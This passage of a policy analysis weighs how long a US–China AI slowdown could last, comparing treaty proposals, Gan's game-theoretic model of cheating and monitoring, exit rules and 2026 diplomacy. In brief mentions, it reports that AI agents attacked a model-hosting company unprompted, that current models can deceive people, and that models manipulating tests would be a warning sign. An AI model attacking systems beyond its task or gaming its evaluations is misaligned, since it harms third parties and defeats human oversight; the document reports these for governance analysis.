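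Technology could also undermine the agreement. Training gradually gets cheaper, and a single discovery could produce years of progress at once. By one estimate, the transformer alone reduced the computing needed for training about sevenfold. Such a discovery would be especially dangerous because inspectors might have little warning. Developers could also find an approach to AI that needed few specialised chips, and inspectors could then no longer learn much by counting chips.

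In November 2025 the authors believed their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but wrote that the political will to do so didn't exist and that delay could make the technical problem worse. They give no probability that the halt would last ten, twenty or thirty years. Their case for a halt lasting decades rests on how much time might be needed and on rules that could work if governments stayed afraid of superintelligence.

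### A twenty-year target

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by staff of the advocacy organisation ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least twenty years. Countries would first pass laws and create institutions to stop anyone from building it. They would then set up international bodies so that rivalry between states, or a rogue developer, didn't cause the system to collapse. With that in place, scientists could work out how to build powerful AI that people can control.

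ControlAI's staff argue that if governments carry out the plan correctly, these measures should prevent superintelligence for twenty years and the international system should remain stable. They therefore claim that a long pause is possible as well as necessary. But their summary of the plan doesn't estimate how likely governments are to carry it out correctly, which is the assumption a forecaster would most want to test. For an agreement to have an even chance of lasting twenty years, its risk of collapse could be no more than about 3.4% a year.

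Rivals have kept arms limits in place for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972 and to give up most medium-range missiles in 1987, both for an unlimited time. Each treaty lasted about three decades before the United States withdrew. But neither treaty required the two countries to forgo a technology that could make their citizens much richer.

### How a halt could end on purpose

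A halt also has to end well. Scher and colleagues suggest keeping it in place until there is a record of solved alignment problems, controls on misuse, expert agreement that the alignment methods work, and a cautious, internationally monitored project to develop AI. They leave the details open.

Earlier treaties offer little guidance on when to end a halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed nine arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly cover governments that want to leave before then.

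Finke considers an agreement that limits the compute used for training and lets the parties raise the limit in steps. A relaxation condition allows the limit to be raised, and a termination condition ends the agreement. A good condition should reflect whether the danger has passed, be easy for everyone to check, and leave governments enough freedom that they are willing to sign. Finke's ratings, which are judgements rather than measurements, show how these aims conflict.

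| Exit rule | Reflects the real danger | Easy to check | Leaves governments free |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exit rule | Medium | High | Low |
| Fixed end date | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
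| Parties set the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High |

The choice of rule affects how governments and companies behave long before the limits end. With a fixed date, a company that expects the limits to expire can spend the last year preparing to race, and its rivals have reason to do the same, so that year may add little delay. The date also gives everyone with a stake a set time to lobby.

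Having no exit rule removes the deadline, but a government that came to think the limits were a mistake would be more tempted to cheat. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most other subjects. Other governments might foresee the cheating and refuse to sign. A right to withdraw makes signing easier, but each party then has to worry that the others will leave first.

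Tying the end of the limits to safety progress gives companies a reason to do safety research, because meeting the conditions would let them return to building more powerful AI. But companies would also look for ways to satisfy the wording without removing the danger. Other conditions would be easy to manipulate to prolong the limits. If the limits could end only after a period without AI-related incidents, someone who wanted to keep them could cause an incident. If they could end only once a particular country had joined a global AI project, that country could keep them in place by staying out.

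Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties can't agree on those conditions by then, they can extend the agreement for two years or let it end. This would make it easier for cautious governments to sign, since they wouldn't be committing to decades. But a government that wanted to race could refuse every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Under the MIRI draft, the same refusal would leave the limits in place. Finke suggests the parties could reduce the risk of such obstruction by letting a smaller group of them approve the conditions.

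The two proposals also differ on how quickly a country should be able to leave. Scher and colleagues want twelve months' notice so that inspectors have time to remove or disable the departing country's chips. Finke recommends four months, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Finke assumes that members can't shut down each other's data centres and obey mainly to protect their reputations. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

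## The case for one to three years

Dario Amodei asks for far less time than Plan A or the MIRI draft would provide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued in September 2026 that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment. He doesn't estimate how long an agreement would last.

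Greenblatt's estimate of one to three years for a slowdown backed by the US government is similar. The most detailed calculation in this range is by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. His paper *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models how long two rival countries would find it worthwhile to keep a mutual pause. In his main example, they would keep it for 18.9 months.

### What Amodei wants the time for

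Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive people or act on their own, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. Current models can do both. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use a slowdown to run AI companies more carefully, align models with human values, study what happens inside them and test them for longer.

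Amodei also thinks the need is urgent. OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps, which needn't happen in strict order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Anthropic has committed itself to this.
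- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this raises legal difficulties, so they would need help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

Only the last step would slow China by agreement, and he expects the least from it. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump has said no to a slowdown.

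Amodei therefore pairs pacing with staying ahead of China. He wants to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, protect models better against theft, and stop Chinese companies from training their own models on the outputs of American ones without permission. These measures would lengthen the American lead, so the democracies could slow down for longer before China overtook them.

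In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities the lead concerns, how large it must be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. The answers affect how long a slowdown could last, because if a short Chinese lead did little harm, the democracies could slow down for longer than their own lead allowed.

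### A lead shorter than the delay

Amodei published a sequel on 30 November. The same day, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had decided to postpone training its next model. Freedom Bunker's blog post *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) relays Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A delay of a year or two would at least use up that lead, unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

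The delays Amodei now proposes are much shorter than a year. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable successors. Amodei wants a law that makes all leading developers wait about 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

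Even if each wait delayed development by its full length, the waits would take four to six generations of models to add up to a year. The real delay would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", as quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. thezvi complains that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

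In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's objection that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate with China. It would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the lead allowed.

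Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how hard alignment is. A slowdown by the democracies might provide most of the necessary time if alignment takes a year or two of work, but no plausible lead is long enough if it takes ten.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

Gan's model treats a follower's own research separately from what it learns from the leader. If *F* is the leader's capability and *B* the follower's, the follower advances at the speed

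d*B*/d*t* = *a* · e^(γ*t*) · φ(*B*)/φ(0) + δ · (*F* − *B*)

The first term is the follower's own research. Its speed starts at a base level *a* and increases at the rate γ as computing power grows. It also increases as better AI makes researchers more productive, an effect that φ measures. The second term is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. It closes a fixed share δ of the gap between the two countries each month, and stops if the follower catches up.

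Suppose 80% of the follower's progress initially comes from diffusion and the rest comes from its own research, which continues at a constant speed. If the leader halts, the follower slows down as the gap closes because it has less left to learn from the leader. Its speed falls to 60% of the initial speed when half the gap is closed, 40% when three quarters is closed, and about 20% near the end. A gap that would take six months to close at the initial speed therefore takes about twelve.

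In Gan's full model, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month through diffusion, which at first accounts for 81% of its progress. Gan calculated these figures rather than measuring them. He took a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and solved for the amount of diffusion that makes them consistent. The 12 months is therefore an assumption. The model shows how much diffusion would produce that figure, but isn't evidence that the figure is right. The Project's range for the lag was four to eight months. In the simpler version of the model, a four-month lag would require diffusion to supply 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lag would require 58%.

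A leader can also slow down without stopping. At full speed, the leader in Gan's model spends half its computing power on making AI more capable, and takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If it cut that share to 5% and put 25% into safety research, Gan's equations imply that the same progress would take about 33 months. This 15-month delay falls within Amodei's year or two, and the follower never overtakes the leader. But at its closest, the follower would need only four and a half months to catch up.

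In this scenario the chance of a global catastrophe falls from 80% in a full-speed race to 41%, and most of the remaining risk comes from the follower, which hasn't slowed down. An even slower leader could take 47 months and still finish at the same time as the follower, but the risk would rise to 67%.

Rules like Amodei's waiting period do badly in the same simulations. Gan tests a rule that makes the leader's researchers use a model that is some months old, and finds that it raises the global risk from 80% to 87% while the follower races. The rule slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the follower get close then. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes. If each country's programme stays dangerous until it finishes, the rule lowers the risk slightly, from 99% to 97%.

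### Why time runs out during a mutual pause

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. In Gan's simulation, the risk falls to 27% with a 12-month mutual pause and 2.3% with a 36-month one, provided both countries comply and the danger ends when the first of them finishes. A longer pause is also possible because neither country is overtaking the other, but either might advance in secret.

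In Gan's model, if the follower cheats, the response window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart. Gan calls this the follower's window. It shrinks during the pause even though the visible gap doesn't, because compute in the model keeps doubling every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that began two years into the pause would have sixteen times the compute and four times the research capacity of one that began on the first day.

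Detection that is fast enough at first can therefore become too slow. If inspectors took ten months to notice a secret programme, they would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later, when the follower would need only 8.6 months to catch up.

Whether a government cheats depends on what it expects to gain. Gan scores the outcomes for each country: 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the rival doesn't respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the rival advances. If inspectors find the secret programme in time, the rival restarts and both countries race. With these scores, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%.

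Deterrence therefore requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*, where *w* is the response window in months and *m* is the average number of discoveries inspectors would make per month of cheating. Halving the window doubles the required discovery rate. The number 0.383 is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0).

Cooperation is worth 1.5 points more than racing, so neither government will take part if monitoring subtracts more than 1.5 points from its payoff. Gan subtracts 27 points per unit of *m*, so *m* can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, inspectors would take 18 months on average to discover a secret programme, and would have a 32% chance of discovering it within 6.89 months.

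The critical window is 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, the burden of the monitoring needed to stop a government from cheating outweighs the agreement's value to that government. The follower's window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9.

| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Discoveries per month needed | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
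| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0 to each government, so by month 24 both would rather race than accept the burdens of continuing the slowdown, although inspectors could still deter cheating. Even before then, the governments might not trust each other, and if each expects the other to race, both will.

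The 32% chance of discovery makes cheating a bad bet on average, but it is also lower than many governments would want, because a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Even if both governments spent the full 1.5 points on the first day, about half of all secret advances would succeed. Governments that insisted on a higher chance of discovery would never sign on these terms.

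### What moves the date

Gan varies one or two inputs at a time and finds that the date moves a great deal.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
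| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The leader's window also shrinks, and a 12-month advance is decisive | 12.4 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer while leaving the race as dangerous as before. In the simulations, it cuts the remaining risk of a 36-month pause by about a third. Gan applies that cut to the risk governments perceive, which raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months.

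Halving the cost of monitoring shortens the critical window to 3.45 months. The limit of 31.8 months in this case comes from the planned length of Gan's pause, which is due to end after 36 months. From month 31.8, the pause would end before a cheater could catch up. Doubling the cost lengthens the critical window to 13.8 months, which is more than the 12 months available on the first day, so the agreement never starts.

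A follower that has equal compute and relies entirely on its own research is harder to deter. If it also starts six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, because it doesn't slow down as the gap closes. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement could start if the cost were half the usual level, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

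This makes chip restrictions useful even to a government that wants an agreement. They keep the follower's own research slow, which gives inspectors more time. But the follower might refuse to sign while the restrictions remain, and Gan's model doesn't include bargaining over them.

### What the model takes for granted

Gan says his dates depend on the inputs and aren't estimates of how long a treaty would last. Several of the inputs come from worked examples by the AI Futures Project: the 18-month journey, the 75% risk of catastrophe at full speed, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time. His results therefore aren't independent evidence for or against the Project's forecasts. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and says he checked all of its output.

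The length of the journey has little effect on the last date. When Gan doubles the length to 36 months, the last date moves only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

The scores matter much more. Gan assumes, for example, that a government values control over the future four times as highly as everything else it would gain from survival, and he writes that no evidence guides these numbers. The risks behind the scores are also milder than the ones in his simulations. When he uses the simulated risks, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting after it discovers cheating, because a race would be so dangerous. Its threat to restart isn't believable until safety research has made a race less deadly, so the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If he lowers the full-speed risk to 25%, cooperation is worth less and ends almost immediately.

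He also simply assumes that the follower has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. The leader's chips multiply during the pause too, so its secret programme would get faster. If a 12-month advance were enough for a decisive advantage, the leader's cheating would become the main worry and the date would fall to month 12.4. If the leader needed the full 18-month advance, the date would stay at month 18.9.

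Gan's assumption that the agreement is lost once the follower passes the frozen leader, on the other hand, shortens the estimate. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day still loses the race, even if the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting. Once ahead, the follower has no one left to learn from, and the leader reaches the final level first, in month 39.6. Secret cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a government could use it for an attack. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating, and the time it needs to pass the leader would not limit the agreement in this way.

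In Gan's model, the follower's secret programme is also as large as its open one would have been. Under Plan A's inspections, a cheater could use only the chips it had hidden. Gan models inspection only as a rate of discovery, not as a limit on the programme's size.

He leaves out false alarms, which could break up an agreement that everyone was keeping. He also leaves out repeated renewals, which could make cooperation easier because each government would have future agreements to lose.

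### If chip growth were capped too

The window shrinks because compute grows, and Gan's proof that cooperation must eventually end holds only if that growth is above zero. If two countries stopped adding chips when they stopped research, a secret programme that began in the fifth year would be no faster than one that began in the first. If nothing else changed, the window would stay longer than the critical length and the agreement could continue indefinitely, though it could still fail for other reasons, including better algorithms.

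A partial cap also helps. Gan reports that the date falls to month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months. A rough calculation with his equations, fitted in the same way, gives about month 35 if compute doubles every year. Slower growth matters mostly because of what builds up before anyone cheats, since halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds only 1.3 months to the time it needs to catch a leader that has just halted.

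Even with a cap, a follower with as much compute as the leader would need less than the critical 6.89 months to catch up, so the two countries would still refuse to sign at the original cost of monitoring.

The growing stock of chips also shortens the delay from a pause. In Gan's simulation, a 36-month pause postpones the final level of AI by only about 22 months, from month 18 to month 39.6, because development resumes with 64 times as much compute. By the same equation, a pause that ended at month 18.9 would gain about nine months. The countries would have to pause for about 23 months to gain one of Amodei's extra years, and about 39 months to gain two. If compute stopped growing during the pause, the delay would be as long as the pause.

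Compute quadruples every year in Gan's main example, as chips do in Plan A. On compute growth, his model favours the MIRI draft, which allows a cap on chip production, but the model leaves out the prosperity that Plan A predicts extra chips will bring.

### What this means for a five-year pause

With the inputs of Gan's main example, governments would stop finding Plan A's five-year pause worthwhile after about 19 months, more than three years before its planned end. Agreeing to a longer pause would not change this. When Gan doubled the planned pause to 72 months in the version of his model with slower AI progress, governments still stopped finding it worthwhile after month 19.1. Matched safety research delayed that point to month 27.8.

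Cheaper monitoring would help more. In a five-year pause, halving its cost would move the date to about month 37, by a rough calculation with Gan's equations. For the pause to last the full five years, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of his original figure, and the leader would have to be able to restart at once. Alternatively, monitoring could stay at its original cost if the countries kept compute from doubling faster than about every 19 months.

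These figures don't apply directly to Plan A. Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, and his model ends at the level of capability where Plan A's pause begins. A rival that cheated in 2035 would already have AI as good as the best human experts and be heading for superintelligence, so it might need much less time to gain a decisive advantage.

Plan A would also bring the two countries to equal capability, because both would develop up to the same ceiling. Gan finds that when two countries have equal capability and compute, a secret programme takes the lead at once, so an agreement can last only if the cheater needs a long lead to do anything decisive. Cooperation ends at month 12.4 if the cheater needs 12 months of progress, and never begins if six months is enough.

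Plan A's safeguards might still make a five-year pause possible. If each country could destroy the other's new data centres, a government that cheated could rely only on its hidden chips and older stock, so chips added during the pause would do little to shorten the response window. Gan also holds the cost of monitoring and the gains from cooperation constant, but he notes that cheaper monitoring or larger gains could offset the shrinking window. Economic growth under Plan A might provide those larger gains.

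## The case that no lasting slowdown would be agreed

The sceptics' best argument is about bargaining over the terms of a pause, which Gan's model leaves out. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the newsletter writer Friedman accepts that the United States and China might both fear losing control of AI. But he thinks this shared fear wouldn't be enough for a deal, because the two governments would still have to settle which of them would end up ahead.

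### Terms that one side would refuse

Plan A would give Chinese companies access to American methods and time to catch up. Friedman thinks these terms are the most likely both to attract China and to make Washington refuse. If the agreement instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would regard it as containment. Inspections can't fix this, because they show whether a government is keeping its promises but give it no reason to go on accepting them.

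An invented example shows when such a disagreement prevents a deal. Suppose each government cares only about its share of influence over the future, which is worth nothing after a catastrophe. The smallest share it will accept under a deal is the share it expects from a race, multiplied by the chance that a race avoids catastrophe and divided by the chance that a deal does. Suppose also that the United States expects 70% of the influence from a race. China may agree and expect 30%, or it may be more confident and expect 50%.

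| Risk of catastrophe in a race | Risk with a deal | Share China expects from a race | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 30% | 47% | 20% | 33% |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 47% | 33% | 20% |
| 5% | 2% | 30% | 68% | 29% | 3% |
| 5% | 2% | 50% | 68% | 48% | Nothing |

In the last row the two minimum shares add up to 116%, so no division satisfies both governments. When the danger is large, they can reach a deal even if both overrate their chances of winning. An equal split, which is roughly what a common capability ceiling would produce, would satisfy the United States only in the first two rows. Friedman's objection is therefore strongest while governments think the danger is small. A real deal would be harder to reach than the example suggests, because negotiators can divide chips and access to models but can't be sure how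 much influence these will bring.

Plan A expects Chinese leaders to worry more as the stakes become clear. Friedman thinks those leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to an international arrangement that exposed sensitive research, limited the armed forces and weakened the Communist Party's authority.

China may also not believe it is losing. In an online exchange with the AI Futures Project, a critic put the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months and noted that China leads in batteries, electricity production, industrial robots and much else. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal but the United States would have more. A deal might be easiest to reach when the two countries are about level, since neither would have to give up a lead. But in Gan's model, evenly matched countries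 have the least time to respond to cheating.

Friedman doubts that either government could deliver what Plan A requires. An American president would have to direct private companies, get money from Congress, win in the courts and, for a formal treaty, obtain the Senate's consent. The Chinese government can direct companies and build quickly, but it is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of work linked to the military. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which control parts of the chip supply, would also bargain for something in return.

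He would start with narrower steps, such as advance notifications, inspectors' access to declared civilian data centres, shared tests for catastrophic capabilities, crisis hotlines and some relief from export controls. Governments could reverse these steps more easily if something went wrong. Most of the steps wouldn't slow AI development much by themselves, though they might make a later slowdown easier to negotiate.

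### A capability that inspectors can't count

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research organisation, argues against even attempting AI arms control. Dodge and Hochberg argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, whereas AI is a general capability. The same model can draft a legal document or a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could count. They also argue that the inputs to AI, such as computing time, trained models, engineers and electricity, can't be inspected or capped. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section that makes this argument.

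The first point is a good objection to a ban on particular uses of AI. It is weaker against Plan A and the MIRI draft, which mainly limit training and the chips it requires. The second point is hard to reconcile with the paper's own policy of denying China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise. That policy also depends on knowing where chips go. Dodge and Hochberg report that Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and that at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. These leaks are a problem for both an embargo and a treaty, although an embargo does not need China's consent.

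Their other main argument is that a slowdown favours the country that is behind. They expect American companies and courts to obey a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party makes sure Chinese developers don't. They see essentially no chance that any treaty would really limit frontier work in authoritarian states.

How much a slowdown helps the follower depends on its design. A mutual pause like the MIRI draft's preserves the gap between leader and follower, but a ceiling like Plan A's lets the follower catch up even if nobody cheats. The argument therefore applies more to Plan A, unless China could cheat without being caught.

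Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control over the key inputs will last roughly five to ten years, and they conclude that the United States should use it to stay ahead. A government that expected its advantage to fade might instead trade some of it for an agreement while it still could. That makes sense only if the government thinks China might keep its word, and Dodge and Hochberg don't think it would.

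### No procedure for joint decisions

Plan A describes in detail how the two governments would watch each other's chips and destroy them if the deal failed. The critic in the online exchange objects that Plan A barely covers how the governments would decide what to allow while the deal held.

In the scenario, a Chinese company gets early results in 2031 on an AI that could keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten and shout at each other until Xi accepts a ban that applies to both countries. Under the general rule, a training practice is banned everywhere if most countries, weighted by their bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

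The critic thinks an agreement should limit what governments can settle by force, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedures were meant to do. But a voting rule that suited the United States would probably be unacceptable to China, and vice versa. Neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

This affects whether governments would sign at all, because each would be giving its rival the means to destroy much of its economy. A country that depended less on AI chips might gain from destroying everyone's, for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The critic also points out that radar can detect a missile launch, but to judge whether an AI project has become dangerous, governments would have to rely on experts who disagree. Friedman adds that exposed data centres could tempt a government to attack first during a false alarm.

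The Plan A author replied that the group had discussed how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. The author thought open research and the threat of destruction would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise the rest. That may be right, but governments could still find the arrangement too risky to sign. The MIRI draft does have a procedure, which gives the United States and China a veto each, but it settles most disputes by leaving the existing limits in place.

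A missing procedure could also shorten an agreement that governments did sign. In an invented example, they face two serious disputes a year, and each has a 2% chance of ending the deal. The deal then has a 67% chance of surviving ten years of disputes. At 5% per dispute, the chance falls to 36%.

### Starting with the means available now

Some supporters of a slowdown think sceptics exaggerate the obstacles. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments could verify limits without new technology by placing human inspectors in each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, question employees and visit data centres, but couldn't change anything. They could check, for example, that a company wasn't letting AI systems conduct AI research on their own,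 or that it did further training on its models only for permitted purposes such as medicine. Chip sales records, satellite images and electricity use would help reveal projects outside the inspected companies.

The commentary claims that such inspections could be enough for many years of delay, during which engineers could develop better methods, but it gives no calculation. It makes a good case that governments could soon begin checking known companies, though finding hidden projects is a separate problem.

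The proposal also makes the bargain harder in one way, because Chinese inspectors would see the American companies' methods. But according to the commentary, China can already steal most of these secrets through hacking, bribery or staff who change jobs. If so, the United States would give up little by opening its laboratories. If secrecy still protects much of the American lead, opening them would be the kind of concession that Friedman expects Washington to refuse.

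AI Frontiers argues that political will is missing but could appear quickly, for instance after mass job losses or an AI-assisted terrorist attack. Such a shock would frighten both governments, but not necessarily equally or at the same time.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a narrower bargain. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who used to run Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, thinks the two governments need only agree in advance on warning signs that would require developers to slow down or pause, not on values or a general speed for AI development. These signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does itself, increasingly skilful attempts to manipulate tests, or a jump in computing power. Because perfect verification is impossible, she would make cheating likely enough to be discovered, and the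 consequences serious enough, that compliance was in each country's interest.

An agreement that takes effect only when a warning sign appears is easier to sign than a lasting limit, because neither side gives anything up before then. But the leading country would usually reach the warning signs first and might have to wait while its rival caught up. The two governments would also have to agree that a sign had appeared, which could cause the same kind of dispute as the one over the Chinese company in Plan A. Choosing precise measurements in advance would help them agree on that, but the leading country might still have to wait.

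### What the two governments did in 2026

The Trump administration calls all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, so its "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China covers AI in general. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) thought Trump's visit to Beijing in May had made AI talks between the two countries more practical. The first official AI dialogue followed in September as part of the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

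Neither government was offering to slow down. On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for pacing, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reported that China's foreign ministry dismissed the American debate as "fear-mongering" the same day. An academic in Hong Kong called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold on to a vanishing market lead. Amodei also wants to deny China advanced chips, so it is understandable that people there read his proposal as containment.

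At their Washington summit later that month, the presidents agreed on the incident channel and further dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described the meeting as producing few breakthroughs, though Xi said that AI must develop under human control. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an investor told AFP that the channel's value will depend on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

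In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Within a week, the United States had signed a pact with nine partners to protect AI supply chains and had moved to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*, quoted a Chinese spokeswoman's objection to "exclusive groupings".

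Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reported that Trump, at the wider summit there, opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. Afterwards he sounded more flexible. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) quotes him as saying that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations" for safety, but not ones that destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

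The most specific result was the understanding that humans should be involved in military AI decisions. Bessent said it wouldn't affect competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The American government hasn't explained whether a person would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation, and China's account included no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

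The US and Chinese governments set their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but it isn't clear whether it took place that day. A few days earlier, an opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), had suggested that the two countries discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Reuters expected the presidents to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

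These events fit Friedman's view that the two governments will accept narrow measures that don't restrict their competition. Xi has proposed sharing AI more widely, especially with developing countries, not slowing it down. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that a grand bargain or arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

### Why the terms matter after the signing

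The diplomacy of 2026 is evidence about whether these two governments would sign a slowdown now. It is weaker evidence about 2029, when Plan A's negotiations begin under a new American president, and little evidence of how long an agreement would last. Friedman reports that the people who wrote Plan A individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening, slightly below the range in Rodriguez and Cox. With their roughly even odds of a breakdown within ten years, that leaves about a 2–8% chance that it starts and then lasts a decade without breaking down. A sceptic could cut the chance of it starting to 1% and still have no reason to change the odds of a breakdown.

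Even if governments agreed to a slowdown, it might end sooner if negotiators had won over the reluctant ones by weakening inspections or postponing the hardest questions. If the terms let China catch up, the American lead would shrink each year, and a later president might decide to leave the agreement while the United States was still ahead.

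## How long limits on compute keep working as algorithms improve

Even if the United States and China agreed on terms and kept to them, a limit on chips would gradually become less effective as algorithms improved. How long it lasts depends on how far a secret project or a country outside the agreement is from having enough compute to build the AI that the limit is meant to delay.

Suppose a group has a fraction *f* of the compute that a dangerous system would need today, and methods improve by a factor *g* each year. The group will have enough when *f* · *g*ᵗ = 1, which happens after

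*t* = ln(1/*f*) / ln(*g*) years

If a group has a thousandth of the compute it needs and methods improve threefold a year, the limit works for ln(1,000)/ln(3), or about 6.3 years. The table shows how many years the limit works at improvement rates taken from several studies.

| Improvement per year | Group has 1/10 | Group has 1/100 | Group has 1/1,000 | Group has 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
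| 1.57-fold | 5.1 | 10.2 | 15.3 | 20.4 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
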